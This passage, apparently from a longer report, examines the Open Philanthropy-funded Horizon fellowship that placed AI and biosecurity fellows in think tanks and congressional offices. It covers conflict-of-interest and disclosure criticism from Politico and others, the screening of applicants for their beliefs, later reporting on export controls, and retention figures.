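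In *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, published the same month, O'Shaughnessy (2023) noted that China's draft rules for chatbots and similar systems included privacy, transparency and a ban on discrimination, all of which democracies also promote. But the rules also required content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and did not mention the government's own use of AI. He concluded that good principles could serve an authoritarian state just as well, and that democracies needed strong courts, regulators and other oversight to give them meaning. He also thought the draft weakened the common American argument that any limit on AI would be a strategic mistake, since China seemed willing to accept limits.

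Nearly all of this work concerns harms that AI was already causing or soon could, such as biased hiring, unsafe cars and state surveillance. This is notable for Pouget, who had come from the Center on Long-Term Risk. His argument that nobody can reliably test neural networks would also matter for catastrophic risks, but he made it with ordinary products in mind. O'Shaughnessy addressed the more extreme fears directly in his September 2023 commentary, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. By then he was in the second year of an extended fellowship or had just finished it.

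Pouget's junior fellowship was limited to a year, but he stayed on at Carnegie and became an associate fellow. He kept writing about American and European regulation. In *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*, Pouget (2023) welcomed the president's executive order on AI as a sign that Washington was an active partner in regulating advanced systems. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) were more constructive about standards than Pouget had been in his first article. They argued that standards should be detailed enough to give legal clarity but flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Pouget also wrote the original version of *Standard Setting*, an online guide to the EU process that other experts updated in 2025. Pouget and Zuhdi have since left Carnegie.

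Joseph Keller worked on AI in the Foreign Policy program at the Brookings Institution. He had a PhD in cognitive science from MIT. He knew Washington better than most of the cohort when he started because he had represented the American Psychological Association to Congress and federal agencies, on subjects including AI and the future of work.

### Economics and civil rights

Siddarth Srinivasan also went to Brookings, but to its Economic Studies program. He was finishing a PhD in computer science at the University of Washington, on quantum information and machine learning, and had only recently become interested in policy. The interests listed in his biography include improving how institutions make decisions and ensuring "safe and steady technological progress". They are closer to Open Philanthropy's own language about the long-term effects of technology than those in the other six biographies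 of AI fellows at think tanks.

Michael Yang was a junior fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a group that defends civil liberties online. He worked on its Equity in Civic Technology project, which deals with how schools and public agencies use data and software, and whether they treat people fairly. Yang had studied algorithmic fairness as a doctoral student at the Australian National University and worked on ethical AI at the software company Salesforce.

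## The second cohort, the move to Horizon and the dispute over funding

Members of the second cohort applied to Open Philanthropy in the late summer of 2022 and were Horizon fellows by the time they began work in 2023. The program changed little. Open Philanthropy kept the same tracks and initial placement lengths, but training for the executive branch and think tank tracks grew from eight weeks to ten, and a set of short answers replaced the long personal statement. All 20 people selected found a host.

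### A separate nonprofit

Remco Zwetsloot, who had run the first round as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, founded Horizon with Joan Gass in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan had always been to set up a separate organization, with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders. The first round convinced him that policy offices wanted fellows and that enough people wanted the work. Open Philanthropy then gave Horizon launch grants, but Zwetsloot said it would need many other donors to last.

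By October 2023 Horizon was legally separate from Open Philanthropy, but it probably still depended heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, without giving amounts. When Politico asked in October 2023 what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

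### Where the second cohort worked

Brendan Bordelon's Politico report of October 13, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, identified at least six congressional offices where Horizon fellows worked but did not name the fellows. One was the Senate Commerce Committee, where the fellow was probably Julia Pan of the first cohort. The table shows the other five.

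| Office | Fellow's subject | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has little to do with AI policy and mostly supports Young's work on a national biotechnology commission |
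| Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | The senator makes his own decisions; no comment on whether the fellow worked on his AI licensing plan |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities |

Heinrich's fellow may have been Max Katz, in a second year. The other four offices took no first-cohort fellows in 2022, so their fellows probably came from the second cohort. But Horizon let fellows spend one year at a think tank and the next in government, so some could have been first-cohort fellows who moved from think tanks. Politico also named the State Department and RAND, a large research organization, as hosts, and neither had taken a first-cohort fellow in 2022.

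Fellows in these offices were close to the main AI bills of 2023. Rounds and Young, like Heinrich, were helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed requiring companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, according to the fellow's biography on Horizon's website.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

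Politico charged that a funder with its own views on AI policy, and ties to AI companies, was paying staff in the offices writing AI bills. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

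Politico also found at least two Horizon fellows, from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, in photographs of the Senate's AI Insight Forum. At this September 2023 meeting, closed to the press and public, senators heard from technology executives and researchers. The photographs show that the fellows had access to the meeting, but not what they did there. Their senators were leading the work on AI, so aides who covered the subject had an ordinary reason to attend.

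Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy's program page listed both tasks among the work congressional fellows would do.

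The foundation's replies were mostly about money. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that the OpenAI payment was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. This makes personal profit an unlikely motive, but Stretton's objection was also about policy. Even without a profit motive, Open Philanthropy had an interest in what Congress did, because it openly wanted the government to take catastrophic risks seriously.

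Zwetsloot came closer to answering that point. He told Politico that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. He later told the Chronicle that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. That rule would exclude a company trying to buy help with a bill, but it would not obviously exclude Open Philanthropy, since Muehlhauser had written that he did not know which policies to back. The foundation could get much of what it wanted if more people in policy jobs understood its concerns.

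The Senate offices' replies are similarly limited, because an aide who explains a technical subject to a senator has some influence over which options the senator considers. Senators do decide their own positions, and Politico reported no case of a fellow changing one.

Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other groups also paid for fellows. Two months later, Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, described a case with more direct industry money. The science association AAAS had just placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, including Heinrich's and Rounds's. About 35 percent of the funding came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the program and helped raise the money. Horizon had contributed $150,000. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing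 fellows.

Stretton also called this a conflict of interest, and compared it to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. His standard would rule out much of the outside technical help Congress gets, not only Horizon's. TechCongress had tried to reduce the problem by giving up corporate money. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon he saw it as "a red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. Horizon recruits people specifically for AI and biotechnology, so its original funder's priorities have more effect on which subjects its fellows handle.

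### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned with secrecy. He told Politico that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation.

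Levine replied that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants only until they could set up their own organization. The public record mostly supports him. Open Philanthropy had published the 2022 grant and the names of the first cohort, and Politico drew on Horizon's website for many of its findings. Fortune's (2023) description of the foundation as "covertly wielding influence" went further than the evidence.

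Skaggs had a better case in asking for "full disclosure". Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on the fellowship since the first grant, because the total depended on how many fellows stayed for another year. Some of Horizon's money is also hard to trace to a donor. The Washington Examiner later reported that millions of dollars had come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy clients. A reporter could find the link to Open Philanthropy, but someone who met a fellow in a government office might not have known about it.

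Politico also missed a connection between Horizon and RAND, which hosted Horizon fellows. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was on Horizon's advisory board in April 2023, according to Brown University Pandemic Center's *The Pandemic Center and the Horizon Institute for Public Service co-host workshop* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring. In September Matheny also joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. RAND said he had no financial interest in the company. None of this was improper in itself, but it shows that a small number of people linked the funder, the fellowship and one of its hosts.

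### The effect on Congress's agenda

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended the Insight Forum, told Politico she worried that talk of human extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the requirements.

Levine argued the opposite, saying that licensing rules for the most powerful models would fall on rich companies and spare start-ups that built less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the rules would give today's leading companies an advantage. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

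The best evidence of a campaign for licensing in Politico's report concerns Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, rather than Horizon's fellows. In April 2023 Alstott wrote in an email that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. RAND confirmed the email and said Open Philanthropy's money did not affect its recommendations. Alstott's proposal supports the claim that people in the foundation's wider network were pressing for licensing, but it doesn't show that fellows were doing so from inside Senate offices. The closest case is the fellow in Blumenthal's office, which would not discuss the fellow's part in the licensing plan.

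Some fellows worked on subjects other than catastrophic risk. Michael Yang's placement was on civil rights, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that other fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa. These examples weaken the idea that the program had a single agenda, but they do less to address Raji's concern, which was about the attention of Congress in particular.

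### Screening for beliefs

Both organizations denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but the selection criteria for the first two cohorts make that denial hard to accept without qualification.

In 2022 the organizers dropped the word "longtermist," which had appeared in the first criterion of the 2021 announcement. Their first criterion was now alignment with the foundation's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. Open Philanthropy's program page asked only for "an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to" the long-term effects of these technologies, so an expert who did not share the foundation's concerns could still qualify under that wording.

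Politico found a third version in a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It described suitable applicants as sharing the foundation's interests in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. The document also said the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to share a particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this language.

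None of the three versions asked applicants to support a policy, and two people who both think AI could cause a catastrophe may still disagree about licensing, or about whether the government should act at all. But the early criteria probably favored people who took catastrophic risks seriously. Venkatasubramanian, who called the fear of cataclysmic AI "speculative science fiction", could hardly have claimed to share the foundation's interest in such risks.

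The denial is easier to believe for Horizon's later rounds. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement from 2025, asks for applicants who know about a technology and want to help solve problems related to it. It does not mention catastrophic risk or the long-term future.

### Export controls and later reporting

In the fall of 2025 the Washington Examiner shifted the argument to export controls, the limits on selling advanced computer chips to countries such as China. Many effective altruists support these limits because they fear what China might do with powerful AI, and national security hawks often support them too.

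The Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention export controls. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had researched whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. This is firmer evidence than Politico had in 2023, because Horizon itself described the work. But the bureau administers export controls, so a fellow there could easily have worked on them regardless of who paid the salary.

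The Examiner's other example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. His office and the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defense bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the act, so the case for a connection is based on timing.

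The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the paper that it took no policy positions, that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that hosts directed the fellows' work. A person close to the institute said some fellows were skeptical of export controls or of effective altruism. The party split is good evidence that Horizon does not serve one party, but it does less to answer Stretton's objection, because a funder can pursue the same policy through both parties, as Banks and Warren's letters suggest.

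By 2026, some conservatives saw such bipartisanship as a tactic. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, had accused the effective altruism movement of hiring Republican-connected lobbyists "to provide them cover". The accusation was not about Horizon's fellows.

Horizon said it existed to address a shortage of experts, and that shortage continued. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, reported that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone directly to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such person. Most technical knowledge came from committee staff. Zwetsloot had told Politico in 2023 that offices needed their own experts so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships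 like his would one day be unnecessary.

### How many fellows stayed in policy

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, had a different complaint. He told Bordelon that outside fellows usually leave Congress within a year or two, so lawmakers never build lasting expertise. Horizon's supporters can cite high retention figures, but these count several kinds of career.

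Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends Horizon to donors, reports the highest figure, with 100 percent of fellows staying in "policy and public service roles" after finishing. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows by then, and some must still have been in their placements. Founders Pledge also cautioned that it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers.

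Horizon said in its 2025 advertisement that more than 90 percent of alumni had moved into full-time policy and government roles, and that 100 percent had gone into policy, public service or graduate school. Both figures can be true if the remaining alumni were in graduate school. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) repeats the "over 90%" figure.

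None of these sources gives the number of people behind the percentages or how long they stayed. The figures appear to record what fellows did next, so Lisa Einstein could count as a success for a government job she left in 2025. They also don't show what fellows would have done without the program, and several of the first cohort already had policy experience. The few fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed did say Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, which is some evidence of an effect.

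Pay may affect whether fellows stay. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in 2023 that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Fellows earned $105,000 at the time. A Rutgers University notice for the cohort starting in 2027 gives a range from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. Some of the increase is because the program now also recruits senior people, but the best-paid fellows may find it harder to move to a government salary.

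TechCongress's retention figure is much lower, but it covers only fellows who stayed in Congress. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay and just under a third were able to. Horizon's percentages also include jobs in federal agencies and elsewhere in policy, so a fellow who left the Senate for a think tank could count as retained even though Congress had lost the expertise.
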